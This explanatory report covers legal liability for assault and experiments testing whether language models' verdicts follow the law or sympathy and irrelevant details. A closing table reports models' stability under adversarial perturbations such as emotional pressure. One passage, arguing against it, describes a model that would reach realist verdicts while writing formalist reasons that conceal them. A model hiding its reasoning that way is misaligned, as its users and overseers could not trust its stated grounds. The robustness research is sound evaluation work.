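# Whether AI legal reasoning follows human legal standards in attributing liability

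## What must the law find before it holds someone liable for an assault?

Legal liability means having to answer in court for a wrong. A criminal court can punish a defendant it finds liable, and a civil court can make him pay the person he hurt. Either finding breaks down into elements (what the defendant did, his state of mind, and what resulted), and each element depends on only some facts of the case. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will also produce verdicts of guilt or liability when given the facts. Researchers have started to test whether the facts that affect a model's verdict are the ones that count in law, and such a test needs an accurate account of the law. Assault is a convenient example because the rules are old and fairly compact, and lawyers in different countries broadly agree on them, apart from some details that matter.

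The *Model Penal Code* (1985) states the elements most explicitly. The American Law Institute, an association of American judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted it in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes and later republished it with notes. No court applies the Code directly, but by 1984 the Institute's director had counted thirty-four states whose new criminal codes drew on it to some degree. A template jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts still repeats its core definition of simple assault and adds that the State must prove the elements beyond a reasonable doubt.

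### One word, several wrongs

In everyday English an assault is an attack. The word has a narrower meaning in the common law, the judge-made law that England passed on to the United States and many other countries. *Offences against the Person, incorporating the Charging Standard*, published by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, defines common assault as intentionally or recklessly causing someone to suffer or apprehend immediate unlawful violence. It defines battery as the intentional or reckless application of unlawful force. A man who raises a fist and makes a stranger flinch has therefore committed an assault without touching anyone. Punching someone who is asleep is a battery, even though the victim feared nothing. These are separate offences in England, although prosecutors charge battery as "assault by beating".

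American drafters mostly gave up the distinction between assault and battery. Section 211.1 of the Model Penal Code defines assault to include causing bodily injury, attempting to cause it, and trying by physical menace to make someone fear imminent serious injury. The states differ on how blameworthy the attacker's state of mind must be. Lumen Learning's *10.2 Assault and Battery*, an open textbook chapter, cites Florida as a state that requires intent or knowledge, Kansas as one where recklessness can suffice, and Rhode Island as one where negligence can.

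Chinese law has no close equivalent of common assault. The nearest charge is intentional injury, under Article 234 of the Criminal Law, which requires an actual injury of some seriousness. Forensic examiners grade the harm, and the police ordinarily treat a beating below the grade called "minor injury" as an administrative matter, not a crime. *Analysis of Characteristics and Relevant Factors of 1 340 Cases* (Long, Hu and Li, 2019) sampled intentional-injury cases from southwest China, and all of them were graded "minor injury level II" or above. This practice reflects a general rule in Article 13 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) that an act is not a crime if the circumstances are manifestly minor and the harm is not serious. Translating the Chinese charge as "assault" therefore hides a difference in the law, since a bite that leaves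 a bruise may be a battery in England but not a crime in China.

The same blow can also be a civil wrong, or tort, for which the victim can sue, so whether someone is liable depends on the charge or claim and on the court hearing it. In common-law countries, a civil claimant has to show only that the facts are more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant can therefore be acquitted of the crime and still have to pay damages. Defences do not carry over automatically. Under section 3.01 of the Model Penal Code, a justification that defeats the criminal charge leaves any civil remedy intact. Chinese courts can decide punishment and compensation together, since Article 36 requires an offender whose crime caused economic loss to pay compensation as well as being punished.

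### The elements in order

A criminal court first considers the defendant's conduct. Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty only if they committed a voluntary act or failed to do something they were physically able and legally required to do. A reflex, a convulsion, a movement during sleep or a wish to hurt someone does not count.

The law must also find a mental state, and the American Law Institute recognised four kinds. A person acts purposely if the result is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Suppose a man injures a woman in a bar with a bottle. If he swung it at her head, he acted purposely. If he noticed the crowd but tossed the bottle over his shoulder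 anyway, he acted recklessly. Both are assault under section 211.1. If he never thought about the crowd, he was at most negligent, and a negligent injury is an assault under that section only if it was caused with something that counts as a deadly weapon. Chinese law defines intention slightly differently. Under Article 14, a person acts intentionally if he clearly knows that his act will cause harm and merely allows it to happen.

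Some offences also require a result and others do not, so whether a consequence matters to the verdict depends on which kind the prosecutor has charged. The English offences that the CPS describes include both kinds.

| Offence | What must happen | What the defendant must intend or foresee | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common assault | The victim expects immediate unlawful violence | That effect, by intention or recklessness | 6 months |
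| Battery | Unlawful force reaches the victim; no injury needed | The use of force, by intention or recklessness | 6 months |
| Assault occasioning actual bodily harm | Harm that is more than transient and trifling | The assault only | 5 years |
| Unlawful wounding or inflicting grievous bodily harm | Broken skin, or really serious harm | Some harm | 5 years |
| Causing grievous bodily harm with intent | Really serious harm | Really serious harm, by intention | Life |
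| Attempted murder | No injury needed | Death, by intention | Life |

The last row is unusual because it covers liability without injury. Someone who fires at a person's head and misses can still go to prison for life, because liability for an attempt depends on what he was trying to do. The Model Penal Code includes the same idea in its definition of assault. A person who tries to cause serious bodily injury commits aggravated assault, a second-degree felony, whether or not he succeeds.

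Where the offence does require a result, the prosecutor has to connect that result to the defendant. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The standard illustration is *Rex v White*, an English case of 1910. According to LawTeacher's *R v White* (2021), a son put cyanide in his mother's evening drink, meaning to kill her. She took a few sips, fell asleep and never woke, but the medical evidence was that she had died of a heart attack. The dose was too weak to kill, and no trace of cyanide was found in her body.

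The son gave his mother poison, intending to kill her, and she died that night, but he had not murdered her because she would have died without the poison. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder, which did not depend on her death. It held that someone who means to kill by slow poisoning is guilty of the attempt as soon as he gives the first dose, even if that dose alone might not be fatal.

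But-for causation is also far too broad a test on its own. If a man's argument with a friend delays her by five minutes and a bus then hits her on the way home, he is a but-for cause of her injuries. Legal causation (also called proximate cause) also requires the harm to be closely enough connected to the conduct to be attributed to the defendant. Under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, the test is how what happened compares with what the defendant intended or risked. If the two differ in more than the identity of the victim or the scale of the harm, the actual harm must at least be of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental in its occurrence". English judges more often ask whether something broke the chain of causation. The free, deliberate and informed act of another person generally breaks it, unless that person was acting in concert with the defendant.

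Reasonable people can disagree about when the chain of causation has been broken. In *Wallace, R v*, published by the National Archives, a woman had thrown acid over Mr van Dongen, leaving him in pain that doctors could not relieve. He died in January 2017 in a Belgian hospital, where doctors lawfully gave him a lethal injection at his request. The trial judge thought that his request and the doctors' act were free and voluntary acts that broke the chain, and withdrew the murder charge from the jury. After an appeal, a jury at a retrial considered the question and decided that the defendant had not caused the death. Guidance for law students from Oxford University Press suggests that the jurors may not have thought anyone could reasonably have foreseen euthanasia as the outcome of an acid attack.

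Some lawyers doubt that the law needs to test for both factual and legal causation. *Causation in homicide* (2024), a discussion paper on the Oxford law faculty's website, raises the possibility that factual causation adds nothing to legal causation, and mentions White as the case to consider. The doubt seems fair for a case like Wallace, where the but-for test is easy to pass and all the difficulty is in legal causation. In White, however, the but-for test is enough to rule out murder, and it also settles much of the two-attacker case below.

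The last question is whether the defendant has a defence. Under section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, force is justifiable if the defendant believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against unlawful force on that occasion. Once there is some evidence of this, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Consent can also be a defence, within limits. In England it can excuse a battery, but it excuses actual bodily harm or worse only in recognised exceptions. Article 20 of the Chinese Criminal Law also protects people who fight off an unlawful attack, although courts and prosecutors have sometimes applied it narrowly. According to China Justice Observer's *China Broadens Criteria for Self-Defense* (2023), victims who injured their attackers risked a charge of intentional injury for years, and the national prosecution service and the police ministry have since issued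 guidance to change that.

### Which facts matter, and to what

Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets out the usual test of relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make some fact more or less probable, and if that fact is of consequence in deciding the case. The second condition is the one that trips people up, because only the governing law can settle what is "of consequence", and it settles this separately for each decision. A material fact, then, is a fact that the governing law makes relevant to the decision being taken. A legally irrelevant fact is one that should not change the decision. (The Model Penal Code has a narrower term of its own, "material element", which leaves out matters such as time limits and jurisdiction.)

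A defendant's anger can be irrelevant, mitigating or decisive, depending on what the court is deciding. Suppose a man hits his neighbour after the neighbour insults his family. His anger has no bearing on whether he struck a blow, and the definition of assault in section 211.1 contains nothing about provocation. After a conviction, however, strong provocation weighs against a prison sentence under section 7.01. If the neighbour had died, anger could also affect the verdict, because section 210.3 reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer acted under extreme emotional disturbance for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse.

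Facts that look trivial can also matter. A victim's occupation should make no difference in an ordinary robbery, but English law has a separate offence of assaulting an emergency worker, for which the prosecutor must prove the victim's job. A victim's age can put an injury in a more serious category. The CPS quotes a Court of Appeal ruling that injuries which would be less serious on a healthy six-foot adult may be grievous on a small child. The date can matter too, because prosecutors generally have six months to start a case of common assault.

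A fact can also be relevant indirectly, as evidence of an element. No definition of battery mentions a quarrel, but a quarrel just before the blow makes it more likely that the blow was deliberate, so a court may use it as evidence of intention. It would be a mistake to treat the quarrel as an element or to forbid anyone to consider it.

These requirements do not depend on what actually influences judges. *LEEC* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 15,831 Chinese criminal judgments, labelled for circumstances that the law prescribes, such as confession and voluntary surrender. The judgments are also labelled for what the paper calls extra-legal elements, including ethnicity and registered residence, because earlier research had linked these to sentences. A program might well predict sentences better by using a defendant's registered residence, but it would be relying on something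 that the law does not make a reason for a longer sentence.

### Andy, Bob and Charlie

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured which facts language models use when they judge a defendant. One of their cases involves almost every rule above. One morning in December 2013, the two defendants, Andy and Bob (all names here are placeholders), tricked Charlie, and all three began to argue. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit Charlie, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. The task is to judge Andy.

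Suppose first that Andy and Bob attacked Charlie independently. Andy's chasing and biting were voluntary acts, and a bite is rarely accidental. The bite caused the slight injury. Nothing in the facts suggests that Charlie was using force against Andy, and an argument does not justify force in self-defence. Under the Model Penal Code, Andy is therefore guilty of at least simple assault, a misdemeanour. In England, the bite is a battery, or actual bodily harm if the injury was more than trifling, and the chase is a common assault if Charlie expected to be struck.

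The axe caused no injury, but it is good evidence of what Andy was trying to do. If he meant to hit Charlie with it and came close enough for an attempt, the Code treats this as aggravated assault, and if he meant to kill, the charge could be attempted murder. If he only brandished it, he was making a threat. A court would want to know how near he got to Charlie and whether he swung the axe.

Under Chinese law, intentional injury becomes a crime only at a certain forensic grade, and "slightly injured" may or may not be a translation of that grade. If the injury from the bite fell below it, Andy may not have completed any offence, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the axe and on Article 23, which covers attempts.

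The bite was not a factual cause of Charlie's death, because the shovel would have killed him anyway, as the heart attack did in White. Factual causation is arguable for the chase, because it may have driven Charlie to where Bob was standing, and without it he might have lived. Legal causation would still normally fail, because Bob struck the blow freely and deliberately and was not working with Andy. A prosecutor would have a real argument only if Andy had been trying to kill, and even then would have to persuade the court that death at the hands of an unconnected attacker was not too remote. If Andy and Bob acted independently, the death, the shovel and the blow should not count against Andy.

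Now suppose that Andy and Bob acted together. Complicity rules make one person liable for a crime carried out by another, for example because they helped or acted together. Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, an accomplice is legally accountable for the other person's conduct and can be guilty of the offence through it. The prosecutor no longer needs to show that anything Andy did killed Charlie. She needs to show that Bob's blow killed him and that Andy, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, encouraged Bob to commit it, helped him, tried to help him or agreed to help him. Two people attacking the same victim at the same moment do not meet this test merely by being there.

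An accomplice may be guilty of a different crime from the killer. Where the offence includes a result, liability under section 2.06 depends on the accomplice's own state of mind about that result. If Andy joined the attack wanting Charlie dead, he is guilty of murder along with Bob. If he knew that Bob might kill and went ahead regardless, he is guilty of manslaughter, or of murder if his recklessness showed extreme indifference to human life. If he should have seen the danger but did not, he is guilty of negligent homicide. If the two had agreed to do no more than shove Charlie, and Bob picked up a shovel without warning, Andy may be guilty only of assault.

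Chinese law reaches a similar result but leaves more to sentencing. Article 25 defines a joint crime as one that two or more people commit intentionally and jointly. If Andy and Bob jointly set out to injure Charlie, the resulting death can count against both, and it steeply raises the available punishment. Under Article 26, a principal offender is liable for all the crimes in which he took part. Under Article 27, someone with a secondary role receives a lighter or mitigated punishment, or none. Andy's lawyer would cite the bite to argue that Andy's role was secondary.

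The facts do not settle which version is right. That Andy and Bob deceived Charlie together is some evidence of a common plan, in the Rule 401 sense, but a plan to deceive someone is very different from a plan to attack him. The facts include no information about an agreement to use violence or whether Andy knew of the shovel. A court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should therefore convict Andy only for his own attack. But one more fact, such as a text message from the night before in which the two men agreed to beat Charlie, would make the death material instead of irrelevant. Anyone who faults a model for weighing Charlie's death against Andy is assuming that no such fact exists.

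A language model gives its verdict on Andy by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and using those probabilities to generate an answer such as "assault" or "murder". In legal judgment prediction, a model takes the facts of a case and predicts the charge, the article of law or the sentence. In the judgments that Xue and colleagues collected, 34% of cases had more than one defendant, so a model doing this task will often have to separate one person's acts from another's.

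## Do models decide by the law or by sympathy for the parties?

A verdict that follows the law should be the same whether Andy drives an ambulance or sells drugs, because neither fact has any bearing on whether he killed Charlie. This property, called invariance, means that a verdict stays the same when only legally irrelevant facts change. A model could achieve it by convicting everybody, so a fair test also has to check for sensitivity, meaning that the verdict changes when a change in a material fact alters the legal result.

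Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested how much language models' decisions depend on the law and on sympathy for the parties. They gave the models the case files from two experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges. Most of the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Whether that makes them better at judging depends on an old dispute among lawyers between formalism and realism. Formalism means deciding by the stated legal rule alone. Realism is the view that judges also do, and perhaps should, weigh justice, policy and circumstance.

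### A general's appeal

The first case concerns complicity. Momčilo Perišić held the highest post in the Yugoslav army during the wars that broke up Yugoslavia, and gave substantial support to the Bosnian Serb army, whose operations killed and injured Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. The legal question was whether an accomplice must aim his help at the crimes, or whether it is enough that he gives substantial help and knows what the recipients are doing.

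In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) turned the case into an experiment with 31 federal judges. Each judge read the agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and had an hour to affirm or reverse the conviction. For half of the judges, the earlier decision held that specific direction is not required, which supports the conviction; for the others, it held that specific direction is required. The experiment also used two versions of the defendant. Ante Horvat was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

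The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted the opposite, that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges never mentioned his character in their written reasons. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same file to 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent rather than sympathy for the defendant.

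Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then ran the experiment on GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. They ran it 100 times, 25 for each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of convictions that each group upheld, calculated from the gaps and counts that Posner and Saran published and from corrected data on the judges. Spamann and Klöhn had corrected that data because three judges had voted against their own stated reasons.

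| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Almost all of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the top row, where a likeable defendant faces an unhelpful precedent. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while the judges mostly reversed it, a gap of 60 percentage points. The gaps in the other rows are 4, 3 and 16 points, and none is statistically significant. GPT-4o's gaps from the students are 9, 4, 20 and 11 points, which are also too small to be significant at these sample sizes.

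The paper's table also makes GPT-4o look less formalist than its summary does. Even when the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld about three in four convictions. Switching the precedent changed its affirmance rate by 22 percentage points, compared with roughly 31 for the students. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards affirming, because appeal courts affirm most of the cases they hear and its training text will reflect that.

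The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured him as when it did not. No theory of judging predicts this, and with about eight judges in each row it may well be noise. The broader finding that precedent moves judges very little has more support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reported on 299 judges from seven countries who decided an international criminal appeal in the laboratory. The effect of precedent was barely detectable there too, and the estimate was smaller than for legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. A later review, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023), found few direct tests of how much the law affects judges' decisions and called the effect in them "puzzlingly weak".

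The earlier decisions were persuasive and not binding, so a formalist judge could have read one, disagreed with it and decided the other way without breaking any rule. Spamann and Klöhn themselves call the precedent "weak". The sympathy effect is harder to excuse, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked a guilty state of mind. That inference seems implausible for regret expressed after the war, in an appeal on a point of law. No judge gave the inference as a reason, but the judges' written reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced them.

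GPT-4o also decided the case from summaries, while the judges could read the original documents. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long and the precedents averaged about 37,000, which was more than the model could take in, so Posner and Saran had it write summaries. A summary of a long decision tends to put the holding first, which may have made the precedent harder to overlook.

Several newer models could read the full documents. Posner and Saran ran the experiment fourteen more times with other models or settings, and the results of twelve runs were closer to the students' than to the judges' (both exceptions used GPT-4.1). But sympathy now made a difference in four of the eight full-document runs. Llama 4 Scout showed the effect at both settings and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, was harsher on the sympathetic man.

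Posner and Saran think the summaries had probably stripped out the subtle cues about character. That fits poorly with their own account of the materials, in which the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word. They ran no model on both the summaries and the full documents, so the cause could just as easily lie in the models. It is also too strong to conclude from this case that language models disregard sympathy, because only some did, and the same model could change with a setting that controls how random its output is.

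Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Its rates differed from the judges' by an average of nearly 60 points and from the students' by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by similar amounts. If Gemini 3 Pro did always follow it, its decisions were far more formalist than the students', and comparing it to them is misleading.

Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o into judging more like a human. They told it that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. Its decisions still showed no sympathy effect, though the precedent effect disappeared. When asked to take a legal realist approach, it still upheld the conviction and offered policy arguments for the existing rule. Only a prompt casting GPT-4o as a legal scholar reviewing the trial court's work produced a sympathy effect. By their description, GPT-4o then agreed more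 often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of the effect seen in judges, but Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges' behaviour.

### A car accident

The other experiment uses a dispute closer to a judge's normal work than a war crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps damages of this kind at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the only remaining question is which state's law applies.

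Klerman and Spamann varied three things, with two versions of each, for a total of eight conditions. The first was the state where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The third was whether Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party, based on details such as working as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

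Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the complete file to GPT-5, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time, 25 times in each condition. The table combines the two sympathy versions.

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
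| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

In the car accident case, GPT-5 was right all 200 times, while the judges were right 32 times out of 61, or 52%. GPT-5's answer flipped whenever the locations of the accident and the parties' home were swapped, and it never changed when the sympathetic details did. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges either, but they differed from GPT-5 in how they applied the law.

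Reluctance to apply the damages cap may explain some of the judges' answers. Given the conditions they happened to receive, 46% of them should have applied Kansas law and its cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion. They distinguish it from sympathy, because a judge can believe that injured people deserve full compensation without caring whether this one is a paramedic. The shortfall was 8 points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard, which would make sense if judges avoid the cap when the law gives them more discretion. None of these differences is statistically significant, and Posner and Saran say they cannot be sure that the bias exists. In an earlier working paper, *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2021) also noted that many judges chose full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

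A preference for the law of the place of the accident could also explain the judges' decisions. In a law-blog summary that Lutzi (2023) posted in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann wrote that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to follow the place of the accident instead. In the bottom row of the table, this preference and a dislike of caps both lead to Nebraska law, which is the wrong answer, and only 6 of 23 judges got it right. The experiment cannot separate the two motives in that row.

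It has a similar problem when comparing rules with standards. Wyoming has a rule and South Dakota has a standard, but their laws also differ in content, because Wyoming's favors the place of the accident and South Dakota's favors the parties' home. If judges complied more often in Wyoming, rules may constrain them better, or they may simply find it natural to apply the law of the place where the crash happened. The 2021 working paper reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards, but the published version reported only "at best weak evidence".

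The 52% figure is even less reliable than it looks. Only 13 judges had Wyoming's rule and 48 had South Dakota's standard, so the figure mostly measures how often judges agreed with the experimenters about what the standard required. Posner and Saran are not convinced that the standard required a definite answer. According to the official commentary, the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment were in Kansas, and Posner and Saran are not sure that this was wrong. Under Wyoming's rule, which gives a clear answer, 10 of the 13 judges got it right. Two of the other three invoked a "public policy exception" to escape the cap.

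Discretion doesn't explain all the South Dakota answers, though. Rodgers moves to another state after the accident, and in 14 of the 26 wrong decisions the judge treated the parties as living in different states, when the law goes by where they lived at the time of the crash. This clear mistake accounts for 9 of the 17 wrong decisions that avoided the cap and 5 of the 9 that imposed it. Because these shares are so similar, the judges were probably confused rather than looking for a pretext. They were also working under time pressure, without clerks or colleagues to catch the mistake.

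The results for other models varied widely.

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

No model showed a sympathy effect. GPT-4.1's errors were systematic rather than random. It was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, which means it applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of the governing doctrine. It would have had a perfect score on a test that used only South Dakota's standard. Both Llama models and GPT-4o showed signs of cap aversion. Twelve of GPT-4o's 21 wrong decisions contained the same mistake about where the parties lived. Seven partly justified the result by the absence of a cap in Nebraska, which none of the 17 judges who made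 the same wrong choice did.

GPT-5's perfect score also needs careful reading because two hundred runs of one model are like two hundred interviews with one person. Posner and Saran accept this and say they aim to measure the model's average response, which can be steadier than any single decision. When they repeated the war-crimes experiment on GPT-4o with the same random seeds (numbers meant to make a run repeatable), 24 of the 100 decisions changed, but the effects of precedent and sympathy were not significantly different.

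Small changes of wording can also affect a model's answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a study in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi tried 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found models unreliable when the phrasing varied. Posner and Saran changed their instructions to GPT-5, telling it that it was in an experiment and that the sympathetic details were deliberate, but it still followed the law every time. They also checked whether it recognised the materials from its training, and it could not name the source. The result is solid for this case file, but other legal questions, or a file with many more kinds of irrelevant detail, could produce different results.

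### Better compliance or worse judging?

Posner does not think GPT-5's record qualifies it to be a judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran treat this point as decisive in *Judge AI*. If strict compliance made GPT-4o a better judge than the professional judges, they argue, the students would be better judges too, which they consider absurd.

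The argument is weaker than they think. Federal judges are surely better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, but they could be worse at keeping a defendant's personality out of a question of law. Experience might teach people when to bend a rule or just make them comfortable bending it. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody knows whether the judges who reversed Horvat's conviction despite a precedent supporting it had seen something important or just liked him.

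Realists have a stronger case on the damages cap. A legislature cannot foresee every dispute, so a judge who can depart from a rule can sometimes prevent an outcome that almost everyone would think unjust. Posner and Saran argue that such departures help the law develop and keep the public's confidence. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages like Parker's. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, a year or two after the federal judges took part in the experiment. On this view, a judge who refused to limit Parker to $250,000 anticipated a change in the law, while GPT-5 applied a limit that the state's highest court had since found unconstitutional.

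But the Kansas court openly considered the cap itself and said that it violated the right to a jury trial, a reason other lawyers could examine and criticise. A judge who finds that Nebraska has the more significant relationship because he or she dislikes the cap hides the real reason for the decision, even if Parker receives the same amount.

Openness is also the strongest reason to prefer compliance with the law. A defendant can appeal against a bad legal argument but can do very little about a judge's unspoken dislike of him, and none of the judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about sympathy. Judges can object to a rule and still follow it. In a bankruptcy journal's discussion of Posner and Saran's work (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), Judge Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, was asked what she does when the law compels her to create a bad precedent. She replied, "I will hold my nose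 and do it." She might add a footnote to explain that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

Discretion can also defeat the purpose of a law. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime, so defendants went to jail on grounds the legislature had excluded. A statistical model that predicted flight from the same information could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, though it was not a language model and did not have to interpret any law. Posner and Saran also offer a realist reading, in which the judges may have been softening a statute that required them to ignore public safety.

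The same disagreement arises when developers choose whether to train a model that judges cases on the law as written or on what realists call the "law in action." *Silicon Formalism* leaves the question open. The best reason to choose the law in action is that it is what people encounter in court. If judges regularly soften a harsh rule, a model that never does so would treat people worse than a court would, and a lawyer who relied on it for advice would mislead her clients.

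Judges' actual practice is difficult to copy, however. The judges' decisions in these experiments mix defensible judgment with sympathy for a likeable general and confusion about where Rodgers lived, and a model trained to reproduce them would learn all three. Published opinions would not help it tell these apart, because judges tend to leave out their less respectable reasons. Posner and Saran call the account that judges give in public the "official story", and suspect that models are formalists because they have learned from it. They add that a model that succeeded in copying practice would decide on realist grounds and write formalist reasons, concealing how it had reached its verdict, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

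For criminal liability, the law as written seems the better standard, at least where it gives a definite answer. The realist case for mercy or good policy would not justify convicting Andy of murder for what Bob independently did with a shovel. The choice is less clear where the law calls for judgment. The Model Penal Code's test for legal causation, whether a result is "too remote or accidental", is a standard like South Dakota's, and competent judges will apply it differently. A model that gave the same answer 200 times on whether Andy's chase was too remote from Charlie's death would be consistent, but the law might allow either answer.

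## Do irrelevant details change a model's verdict?

In the sympathy experiments, Posner and Saran varied how likeable a general and the two people in a car accident were. Case files contain many other legally irrelevant details, from the defendant's home town to the spelling in a witness statement. Researchers have tested models on dozens of these details, nearly always with some form of perturbation test.

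A model might convict Andy of battery for his bite. To test whether irrelevant details affect that verdict, a researcher changes one fact that the law ignores, such as the day of the attack, and leaves every other word the same. She gives the new version to the same model in a fresh conversation, so that its first answer can't affect its second, and compares the two verdicts. She repeats this for hundreds of other cases and counts how many verdicts changed. If the model is choosing prison sentences, she measures how many months the edit added or removed.

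She should also run the original version twice, because models can give different answers to the same case, as GPT-4o did in the war-crimes experiment. If 20% of verdicts change whether or not the case is edited, the edit probably had no effect.

### Why a stable verdict is not enough

A full test measures both invariance and sensitivity, each as a fraction:

- Invariance = verdicts that stayed the same ÷ cases in which only an irrelevant fact changed
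- Sensitivity = verdicts that changed to the new correct one ÷ cases in which a material fact altered the legal result

A model can score perfectly on either one and still be useless. The table shows two such models judging Andy for battery.

| Change to the facts | Correct verdict | Model that always convicts | Model that acquits after any edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
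| The attack was on a Tuesday | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Andy drives an ambulance | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Andy bit Charlie during a seizure | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Charlie was strangling Andy, who bit to get free | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| **Invariance** | | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that published the case of Andy, Bob and Charlie, set out to measure both. They sort changes to a criminal case into nine types.

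| What changes | Examples | Should the answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal and procedural traits | Defendant's gender or wealth, victim's traits, level of court | No |
| Wording | Paraphrase, reordering, irrelevant background | No |
| Law cited in the input | Similar but inapplicable statutes, invented authorities | No |
| Minor facts | Immaterial additions, another description of the same element | No |
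| Pressure on the conclusion | Emotional framing, unrelated past behaviour, orders to reach a verdict | No |
| Elements of the offence | Conduct, role, amount, severity of harm, causation | Yes |
| Mental state | Intention instead of negligence, knowledge instead of ignorance | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, attempt, surrender to the police, reoffending | Yes |
| Boundary between similar offences | Theft or fraud, intentional injury or intentional homicide | Yes |

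The model has to name the articles of Chinese criminal law that apply. All the results on changed cases come from GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI in December 2025 and the newest model in any of the studies below. Chen, Cai and colleagues used it in four ways: with a plain prompt, with a prompt that leads it through the legal reasoning step by step, with worked examples, and inside their own system, LexGuard, which uses a logic solver to check each article against the facts.

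| How they used GPT-5.2 | Exactly right after a material change | Same answer under attack | Right answers that the attack spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 69% | 6% | 56% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 71% | 4% | 54% |
| Worked examples | 74% | 7% | 54% |
| LexGuard | 77% | 26% | 50% |

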